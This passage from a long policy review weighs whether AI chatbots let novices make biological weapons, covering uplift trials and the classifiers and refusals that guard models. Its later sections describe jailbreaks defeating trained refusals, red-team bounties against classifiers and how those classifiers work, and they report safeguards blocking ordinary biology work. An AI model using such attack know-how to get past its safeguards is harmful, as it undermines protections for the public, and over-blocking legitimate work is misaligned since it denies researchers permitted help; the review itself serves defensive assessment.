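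This difficulty will shrink if models make fewer mistakes, and Torres thinks newer models are less prone to such errors than the ones his team tested. A failed experiment can also reveal a mistake the user missed, and models have become good at answering written questions about why experiments fail. It is less clear whether that helps a beginner who can't describe what went wrong. Recent tests still find a gap between answering questions and completing a whole task. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found models stronger on biology questions but still struggling with the start-to-finish design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use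 routinely.

Automation could also weaken the tacit-knowledge argument by reducing the amount of manual work required. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* argues that AI may not transform the risk but could erode the tacit-knowledge barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. TAB points out that commercial laboratories that customers control over the internet already do some manual tasks. Using these services still takes specialist knowledge, though AI may reduce that too. The argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about beginners at a laboratory bench today than as a forecast for the next decade.

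### Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State

Sceptics often point to Aum Shinrikyo because the sect had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, all of which a lone novice lacks, and spent years on biological weapons. The most detailed reconstruction, led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, lists at least six attempted biological attacks from 1990 to 1995, one using anthrax and five using botulinum toxin. All of them failed, as Sørensen recounts. The sect had trouble with the organisms and never worked out how to spread what it had. It also interrupted its program repeatedly, destroying material and equipment for fear that the police were about to arrive. It then turned to chemistry and in 1995 released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

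Islamic State had more people and at least as much money. At its peak, its chemical and biological weapons programs had hundreds of staff and more than ten million dollars a year. Sørensen writes that it carried out dozens of chemical attacks but, on the documented record, never had a usable biological weapon.

If organisations like these failed, a loner with a chatbot should find it harder still. A chatbot can't provide colleagues or a place to work unobserved, and Aum lacked security even in its own buildings. One hypothesis, however, is that Aum's lead scientist, a virologist, misunderstood something basic about the bacterium he was working with, and a good model might have corrected that kind of error. Aum's trouble with delivery is also weaker evidence about the contagious agents that worry Anthropic most, because neither botulinum toxin nor anthrax normally spreads from person to person.

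The case supports the developers in one respect, since it shows that a group with serious resources wanted to kill on a large scale and kept trying for years. A lack of skill and organisation held it back.

### Why attacks are so rare

Biological attacks are rare. TAB counts one large-scale military use of biological weapons, by Japan in China between 1939 and 1942. Few terrorist attacks with such weapons have caused illness or death. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh sect contaminated restaurant food in the United States with salmonella and made hundreds of people ill. The best-known fatal case is the 2001 anthrax letters.

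For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity specialists with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are both hard to make and bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a contagious disease, and can't vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI could make most of these alternatives easier too, so Olvera doubts that it has yet changed which weapon an attacker would choose.

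Two of the specialists estimated how many Americans have the means to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000, and thought that including private companies could multiply it by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 trained people. He assumed that a tenth have one piece of specialised knowledge, that a tenth of laboratories have the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough. That leaves 40 to 70 people.

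Montague's method probably gives too low a figure, because people with the specialised knowledge are more likely to work where the equipment is, but it still helps show what a chatbot could change. If AI gave everyone in his starting group the missing knowledge, the total would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, and the lack of equipment and privacy would still rule out the rest. However, the calculation leaves out novices, whom the developers expect AI to add.

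### Mauroni's case for spending elsewhere

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni, who writes about policy on weapons of mass destruction, disagrees with Hersman and Nelson as well as with the AI companies. He also answers Nabi's *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), which argued that American policy wrongly treats natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as one problem, and so spends too little on threats that an adversary designs with AI. Mauroni likes the distinction between the two but wants to spend the money on natural pandemics, which he considers far more probable.

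Mauroni imagines a model without safeguards giving technical information to an angry loner with a high-school education. He considers five requirements that the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg listed in 2005, from obtaining the right strain to dispersing the product. Mauroni grants that AI could help with the middle three, which cover handling, growing and storing the organism, but he considers the first and last big obstacles that alarming articles leave out. In any case, he expects the loner to buy a rifle instead. He thinks governments with weapons programs could manage with traditional agents, and he challenges readers to name a terrorist group with such ambitions.

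Mauroni's concession about handling and growing an organism is surprising, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks instructions can't teach that hands-on work. The sceptics evidently disagree about which steps remain difficult with AI. Mauroni's two remaining obstacles, obtaining a strain and dispersing it, are also weaker than he suggests. Obtaining a strain is less of a barrier while suppliers fill orders for dangerous DNA, as nearly all did in the test that Amodei cites, and dispersal is a problem mainly with agents that don't spread by themselves. The lone attacker he describes is also less capable than the person in the companies' thresholds, who has at least basic scientific or technical training.

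The point about rifles is stronger, because better laboratory advice doesn't change what a violent person would choose. Mauroni wants governments to gather intelligence on particular states and groups and to raise laboratory security standards. Both measures would work whether or not an attacker used AI.

### The early evidence under review

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) examined the published research behind the concern. Some of the team worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, so some of the scepticism came from within the industry. They found four studies of people using language models to plan an attack, one of them the MIT exercise, which lacked a comparison group. RAND's study had 45 participants, and the teams with a language model did not score significantly higher than those without one. OpenAI's had 100, half of them with biology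 doctorates, and found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully publish its methods. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had a part in all of them except the MIT exercise, so they were not fully independent.

Peppin and colleagues also objected that the studies measured only an early stage of an attack. Someone with better information still has to make the agent and release it, and no study had linked help with information to success at those later stages. They recommended studying the whole chain and paying more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology. They concluded that harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

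RAND's study found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Its 45 participants worked in teams, which left few plans to compare. The finding about planning was also soon outdated, because by mid-2025 Anthropic's planning tests showed a clear advantage for people using Claude. The objection about later stages lasted longer, because researchers began to address it only with the 2026 laboratory trial, in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage.

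The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, where one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Reassuring results may be out of date by the time governments read them, and so may alarming results about safeguards that companies have since improved.

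### What the developers answer

The developers can reply that attacks may have been rare because they were hard, in which case their past rarity is weak evidence of safety once AI makes them easier. Amodei makes essentially the same point when he argues that few people have both motive and ability. Nabi agrees that technical difficulty can no longer be relied on to prevent attacks, and he quotes Anthropic's concern about "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh".

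Aum's experience supports the reply, since the sect had the motive and failed for lack of ability. The rarity of crude attacks is harder to square with it. If attacks were rare mainly because people lack skill, those that take little skill should be fairly common, and they are not. Amodei could fairly answer that a person who wants to kill millions has no use for contaminated food, but that narrows the worry to people who specifically want a pandemic. McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, is an odd example of such a person, because he wanted to kill many people and found that explosives were enough, much as Olvera's specialists would predict.

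The developers' other answer is that precautions cost little compared with a pandemic, which nobody can undo. Righetti's central estimates imply that AI could add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Even on the fairly sceptical assumption that only a tenth as many people would attempt an attack as he assumes, the figure would be around 1,200. Running classifiers adds a few per cent to the cost of a model, which looks worth paying if they prevent even a modest share of those deaths.

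Public spending on AI testing is small too. Nabi reports that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has asked for at least 8 to 10 million dollars a year for the US government's AI safety testing, compared with roughly 20 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2024. The request is about 0.05 per cent of the pandemic figure, so meeting it would hardly crowd out the pandemic work that Mauroni wants.

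But safeguards can have drawbacks beyond the price of a classifier. Sørensen writes that Anthropic's limits have stopped a DNA-design program, useful for ordinary biology, from working with a leading model. CSET's *AI and Biorisk* also warns that focusing on AI alone may distract governments from existing gaps in biosecurity. The argument that safeguards are worth having because they are cheap therefore works for measures that do some good and have few drawbacks. A broad ban on biological questions would need a separate justification, because it could delay the vaccines and treatments that limit a pandemic.

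TAB concludes that, on current data, AI is unlikely to substantially lower the barriers for people with little or no specialist knowledge. It still suggests mandatory screening of DNA orders across the European Union, and cooperation with AI companies to identify users with malicious intent. Its reasons include the severity of the possible harm and the variety of possible attackers. Screening would apply to trained people as well as beginners.

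### Where the camps disagree about the facts

The developers and the sceptics disagree first about how much practical skill a model can teach. Amodei expects weeks or months of guidance could be enough to teach it, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks much of what matters can't be taught through text. Longer laboratory trials with newer models could narrow this disagreement. Until then, the Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers not to assume that impressive answers mean real capability, or that today's obstacles will last.

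Critics who think the safeguards target the wrong people disagree with the developers about who gains most from AI. CBB judges that competent people benefit far more than beginners. Righetti assumed nearly the opposite, that AI would help science graduates far more than it would help laboratory biologists. Both could be right, because Righetti counted people who become able to make a virus of known complexity, whereas CBB mainly considers what skilled people could invent. A trial that gave novices and experts the same tasks would test only part of CBB's claim. Nelson is particularly concerned about people with intermediate expertise, whom most of the early studies did not examine separately.

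All three camps also need to know how many people could already carry out an attack. For the United States, Montague estimates a few dozen and Sharkey estimates thousands. Righetti's central figures imply about 200,000 capable science graduates, but he counts anyone who could do the laboratory work, while Montague also requires access to a suitable laboratory. If many thousands of people are capable and almost none of them attack, then the wish to cause a pandemic must be extremely rare, at least among trained people. If only a few dozen are capable, we can infer almost nothing from the absence of attacks about how many others would try.

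## Do chatbots make novices capable?

Amodei and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree about whether a chatbot can teach laboratory skill, and several experiments bear on the question. Novices with a recent AI model do far better than novices without one at answering questions or writing a plan, but the published trials of laboratory work show little or no clear benefit. Those trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

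### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial gives two groups the same task. One group can use an AI model and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so talented or unusually determined people are equally likely to end up in either. If the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the reason.

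*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices. Filters blocked the control group's access to chatbots and to the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. The researchers also blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask a friend who knew biology.

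A poor result in a trial could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to share it. Anthropic's planning trials therefore used versions of Claude without safeguards, and Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. These trials estimate what people could do with help that developers normally try to withhold. RAND left the safeguards on in its 2024 study, so its result reflects both the models' knowledge and their refusals.

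Graders should not know who had the chatbot, since knowing could unintentionally bias their marks. In Cambridge, participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers who did no grading mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how hard they tried, and no trial of this kind can avoid that.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, say that such a task must above all be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. It should also be so hard that hardly anyone in the control group succeeds, because researchers can't measure how much a model helps on a task that people manage without it. And it should resemble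 the imagined attacker's work and use the equipment the attacker would have. But if almost everyone fails, a trial needs a great many people to detect a difference between the groups.

### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

The 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI tested GPT-4-generation models on written tasks and found no statistically significant benefit. In OpenAI's trial, participants with the model scored slightly higher on accuracy than those without it, by 0.88 points out of ten for biologists with doctorates and 0.25 for students, but differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

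Anthropic found a much larger effect in a 2025 trial that led it to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. People with only the internet averaged 25% and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, 2.53 times as high, with a margin of 13 points either way for both groups. Those with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42%.

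Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that five or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but close enough that the company could not rule out the need for stronger protection. That was a sensible conclusion from a small trial. If the 13 points describe the uncertainty in each average, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6, a range far wider than the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. The trial also could not have reached the upper threshold, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only four.

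Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not describe how it assigned people to the groups. This matters because one or two strong participants can shift a group's average. Every plan still contained a critical error, whether or not the participant had used Claude.

Few companies have published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index that grades AI developers on safety, credited only Anthropic among seven companies with such a trial, although OpenAI had run its own the year before. Anthropic has not repeated the planning trial on its strongest models. It already gives them the stronger safeguards, so it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might need less protection. As a result, the public figure for novices still comes from Opus 4, released in May 2025.

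### A test on which models beat virologists

The concern about newer models rests partly on tests that don't involve novices. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its questions cover problems that come up in virology experiments and often include a picture. In the hardest version, each question has several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones.

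Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with access to any resource except AI models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them in early 2025, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% a year later, and *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's testing, gives 57.4% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Since every recent model beats the experts, Anthropic now reports the score only to follow the trend.

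These results show that the models can answer many questions about why experiments go wrong, but not whether a beginner could use that help. Specialists wrote the questions in technical language and had already selected the relevant details. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter before asking.

### The first laboratory pilots

Two small laboratory trials with novices preceded the Cambridge one. In 2024 Anthropic gave basic laboratory tasks to eight people, some of whom had Claude. It saw no sign of uplift, mainly because everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people think, but the trial was too small and its tasks too simple to establish that.

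Romero-Severson and colleagues published the second pilot, run at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, in December 2025. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a human protein, a routine job that takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the other group.

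o1 may have helped, but these results could also be due to chance. If the model had made no difference, a first-attempt split at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. Specialists also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the results don't show what beginners could do without expert help.

The researchers learned more from watching the volunteers. In an early version of the study, volunteers talked to a version of ChatGPT that accepted audio and visual input, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines did not have. Using o1 with text seemed to solve that problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such trials should concentrate on how people use a model and where they go wrong, because people and circumstances vary too much for a simple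 test of statistical significance. That is good advice for a pilot, but a company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards still has to know roughly how large the effect is.

### Novices at a keyboard

On written tasks, meanwhile, novices with AI made large and statistically clear gains. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology experiment. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not give the number of participants.

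*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader study that used eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with models could consult several and compare their answers. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

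That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The gain is still large, but novices with the best models of mid-2025 got most of these very hard questions wrong.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Assisted novices also outscored experts on two of the three other problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the conditions were not quite equal.

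The study's 57 participants also did different tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the VCT result depends on them. The researchers did not assign these ten at random, but each alternated between working with and without AI, which at least prevents differences in ability from distorting the comparison. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most did one long computing task each.

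On one of those long tasks, the models gave no advantage. Participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of what the models could have contributed. If so, part of a model's value to a novice is finding the right source.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

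In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the trial whose result most forecasters had got wrong. The nonprofit Active Site ran it, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. No participant had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science.

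Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and making that virus) stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 after its release partway through the study.

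Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It therefore can't show that the models were useless. But it counts heavily against the very large effect that the researchers had planned for and the forecasters had expected, since 27% of the AI group would have been about 21 people.

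Other measurements leaned towards a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task widened to 80% against 63% and was statistically significant. The researchers also split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

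A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive trend that falls short of significance. That seems fair, but the trend is in partial progress, and the rate of complete success was, if anything, slightly lower with AI.

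The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. Some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. So the few who succeeded without AI did not show that they could carry out a whole project alone.

### Why the gains shrink at the bench

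Some of the contrast between written and laboratory trials comes from the scoring. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit, and the average score rose from 25% to 63% with AI. If they had counted only plans without a critical error, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift. The Cambridge trial's main measure was all-or-nothing, and the advantage of AI appeared mostly in the partial steps. Both trials are consistent with AI helping beginners get further without helping many of them finish.

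The tasks also differ in how much the person has to contribute. On a written question, a novice can hand in the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs that participants often did this, and on most of the problem sets the best model working alone scored higher than novices using models. A written trial therefore largely measures the model's ability, while the result of a laboratory trial also depends on how well the person carries out the model's advice.

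Sceptics attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, and the Cambridge trial gives this explanation some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, while a chatbot mostly describes it. But the results across tasks do not fit the explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on touch, sight and sterile habits, and experts had expected beginners to struggle with it. Yet more than half of the control group managed it without AI or a teacher, and it was also the task where AI seemed to help most. Assembling DNA, which involves much more planning on a computer, was far harder.

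The DNA task was difficult partly because the models frequently produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Inaccurate advice could shrink as an obstacle faster than a lack of manual skill, because developers can make a model more accurate without training anyone in lab work. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models released since the trial make far fewer errors of this kind.

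Beginners are also poor at noticing such errors. More than 80% of the AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues tried to check what the models told them, yet when they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. People without AI were even more overconfident, and were right about 35% of the time when completely certain. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a quiz, because a wrong sequence can waste days before anyone finds out.

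Participants may also not have used the models well. Four in ten of the AI group in Cambridge never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Better use of AI might have produced better results, but heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its own unpublished laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Neither finding shows whether more use helps, because people who ask more questions may be more motivated or may be having more trouble.

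### Who counts as a novice

The novices in these trials had very different backgrounds. In Cambridge they were mostly students, half of them in biological subjects. At Los Alamos they were employees of a national laboratory, new to biology but probably used to technical work. The ten people who took the VCT had studied subjects such as philosophy and political science. A model could help one of these groups much more than another, so differences in results between trials may partly reflect differences between the participants.

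None of the laboratory trials measured how much a model would help an expert. Experts can recognise a bad answer and ask a precise follow-up question, so the errors that held back the Cambridge novices might not hinder them much, but they also need less help. OpenAI and Anthropic have run written trials with PhD-level biologists, but the laboratory result for beginners can't replace a laboratory trial of trained people. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Cambridge study, makes the same point in his article for METR. He expects expert trials to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

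Volunteers also differ from attackers, whose circumstances a trial can't easily reproduce. The Cambridge participants earned an hourly wage and could not study the subject outside their sessions. A determined attacker could study it every evening for a year, but without a well-stocked laboratory or safety staff. The extra study would make success more likely and the lack of support would make it less likely, and nobody knows which matters more.

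### What would settle the dispute

A repeat of the Cambridge trial with current models would be the most useful next step, but none appears to have been published. Four new leading models came out while the original trial was running. In a proposal published by METR, Righetti suggests running a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. He argues that waiting a few months for a result may be tolerable because a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it controls if a later trial shows they are too weak. This argument does not apply to a model whose weights are already public.

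Staff time and experience are bigger obstacles to running these trials than money. The Cambridge trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and few teams have the experience to run one. It cost $1.9 million, less than a leading written test of biology skills cost, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

The smaller the effect of AI, the larger a trial has to be to detect it. If AI raised the success rate from about 5% to 25%, another trial with about 75 people in each group would almost certainly detect the difference. The forecasters' view of the danger also depended on the trial's result. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that half of the participants succeeded, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did.

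A reassuring result is much harder to establish. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in Cambridge, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the control group's 6.6% success rate. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they are right, a repeat of the same size would probably again find no significant difference, which could leave the disagreement unresolved.

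A trial that could change minds would therefore have to be larger and answer the objections to the first one. Participants would need to be taught to use the models properly, including with photographs, so that a poor result could not be blamed on badly asked questions. They would take one harmless product through every stage instead of doing separate tasks. Some would have no AI, some a model from 2025 and some a current one, to show whether progress in the models improves results in the lab. People with intermediate and advanced training would attempt the same work, since the dispute is also about who gains most.

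If well-trained novices using current models still failed as often as people with only the internet, Amodei's scenario of a model guiding an average person through the work would be hard to defend for those models. If a quarter of them succeeded, sceptics could no longer argue that the need for practical skill keeps beginners out, though they could still argue that materials are hard to get and that few people want to cause a pandemic.

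Companies have to start building safeguards before they know whether chatbots make novices capable. Righetti notes in his article for METR that recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to show large uplift would have to leave a capable model unprotected in the meantime or delay its release.

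## Do refusals and classifiers stop a novice, and at what cost?

Since 2025, AI companies have published a lot about how well their refusals and classifiers work. Trained refusals give little protection by themselves, because anyone can look up a jailbreak that defeats them. Classifiers are much stronger, and skilled testers have usually needed tens of hours to get past them. The main drawback is that these safeguards also block people with ordinary reasons to ask about biology. This problem grew sharply in June 2026, when Anthropic began blocking almost the whole subject on its best public model.

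### Why refusals were not enough

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples, which makes refusal a tendency rather than a fixed rule. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models with a newer method called safe-completions, which trains the model to give a safe, general answer where an older model would have refused outright.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not think refusals alone could protect the model. It pointed out that many universal jailbreaks were already public, and that they bypassed the refusals of most AI models while keeping the answers detailed and accurate. A novice could therefore search for a jailbreak online instead of having to devise one.

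Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks, and tried them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its training. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of them succeeded. Most improvised attempts would succeed less often, but a novice could copy a good jailbreak from the internet.

Refusals may not have become much harder to defeat since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the flagship version, Sol, resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors when tested without its surrounding safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled dangerous requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, though that comparison covers many subjects besides biology.

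### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's solution was to add classifiers around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trains them from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. The list includes harmless subjects as well as harmful ones so that the classifier learns to tell them apart. When the threat changes, the company can rewrite the rules and train a new classifier.

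The researchers then used a language model without safety training to write requests on each subject in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. They used software to translate these examples, reword them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added a large set of harmless questions from contractors to make the classifier less likely to block harmless requests.

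In the original design, one classifier checks the user's message and another checks the model's answer as it appears. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but interrupts more harmless ones, so a company that chooses a threshold also decides how much to inconvenience its users.

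### How well the first version held

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a strict prototype safeguard, and about 180 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that made the model answer ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

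Anthropic then built a milder version, which cut the success rate of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured that rise in a sample of 5,000 conversations and reported that it was not statistically significant. The rise amounts to only 19 conversations, too few to measure the rate precisely. If the estimate is right, the classifiers would wrongly stop about 3,800 conversations in every million.

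In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company estimates that the four worked for an average of 50 hours each, and that none worked for less than 33.

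The challenge favoured the attackers in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether each answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, whereas in normal use it could repair weaknesses as they appeared. On this evidence, a novice working alone would probably not get past the classifiers, but might if someone skilled published a method.

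Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also tested how much undisguised dangerous material its classifiers would block. The classifiers blocked every item from the company's own trial on planning a biological attack and 72.3% of the questions or answers in the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which models beat virologists. Such blocking would keep much of the help that worries experts from a novice, but also from a virologist whose experiment had failed for ordinary reasons.

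### A cheaper second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system designed to use less compute and resist attacks better. It evaluates each answer together with the question, because an answer that looks harmless alone may look different alongside the request that prompted it. A "probe" first screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision with the probe's score as one input. The probe is a small calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes, and it takes very little compute.

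Anthropic ran the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, recording what it would have blocked. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0. In the month that paper was published, Amodei gave a figure of nearly 5% for some models, so the overhead depends on the model and the version of the classifiers.

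The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
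| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large. Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline comparison suggests, because the company compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in early 2025. In the new measurements, the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the fall was about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

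The evidence that the final system resists attack better is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three to four expected at the older design's rate. If the final system were no better than the older one, a result at least this good would still occur about 12% of the time. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours of work. Specialists outside the bounty program did find some for the version with two ordinary classifiers, but they used automated tools and a great deal of effort, so their success is a warning more about organised attackers than about novices.

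### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages, but its first check is simpler. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the system for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. A fast classifier first identifies whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which of three categories, if any, the answer belongs to and whether the user may see it.

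- **Biological weaponization** covers help that has almost no legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** covers practical help with designing, changing or growing agents that can reproduce themselves, including for vaccines and treatments.
- **Low-risk dual-use biology** covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

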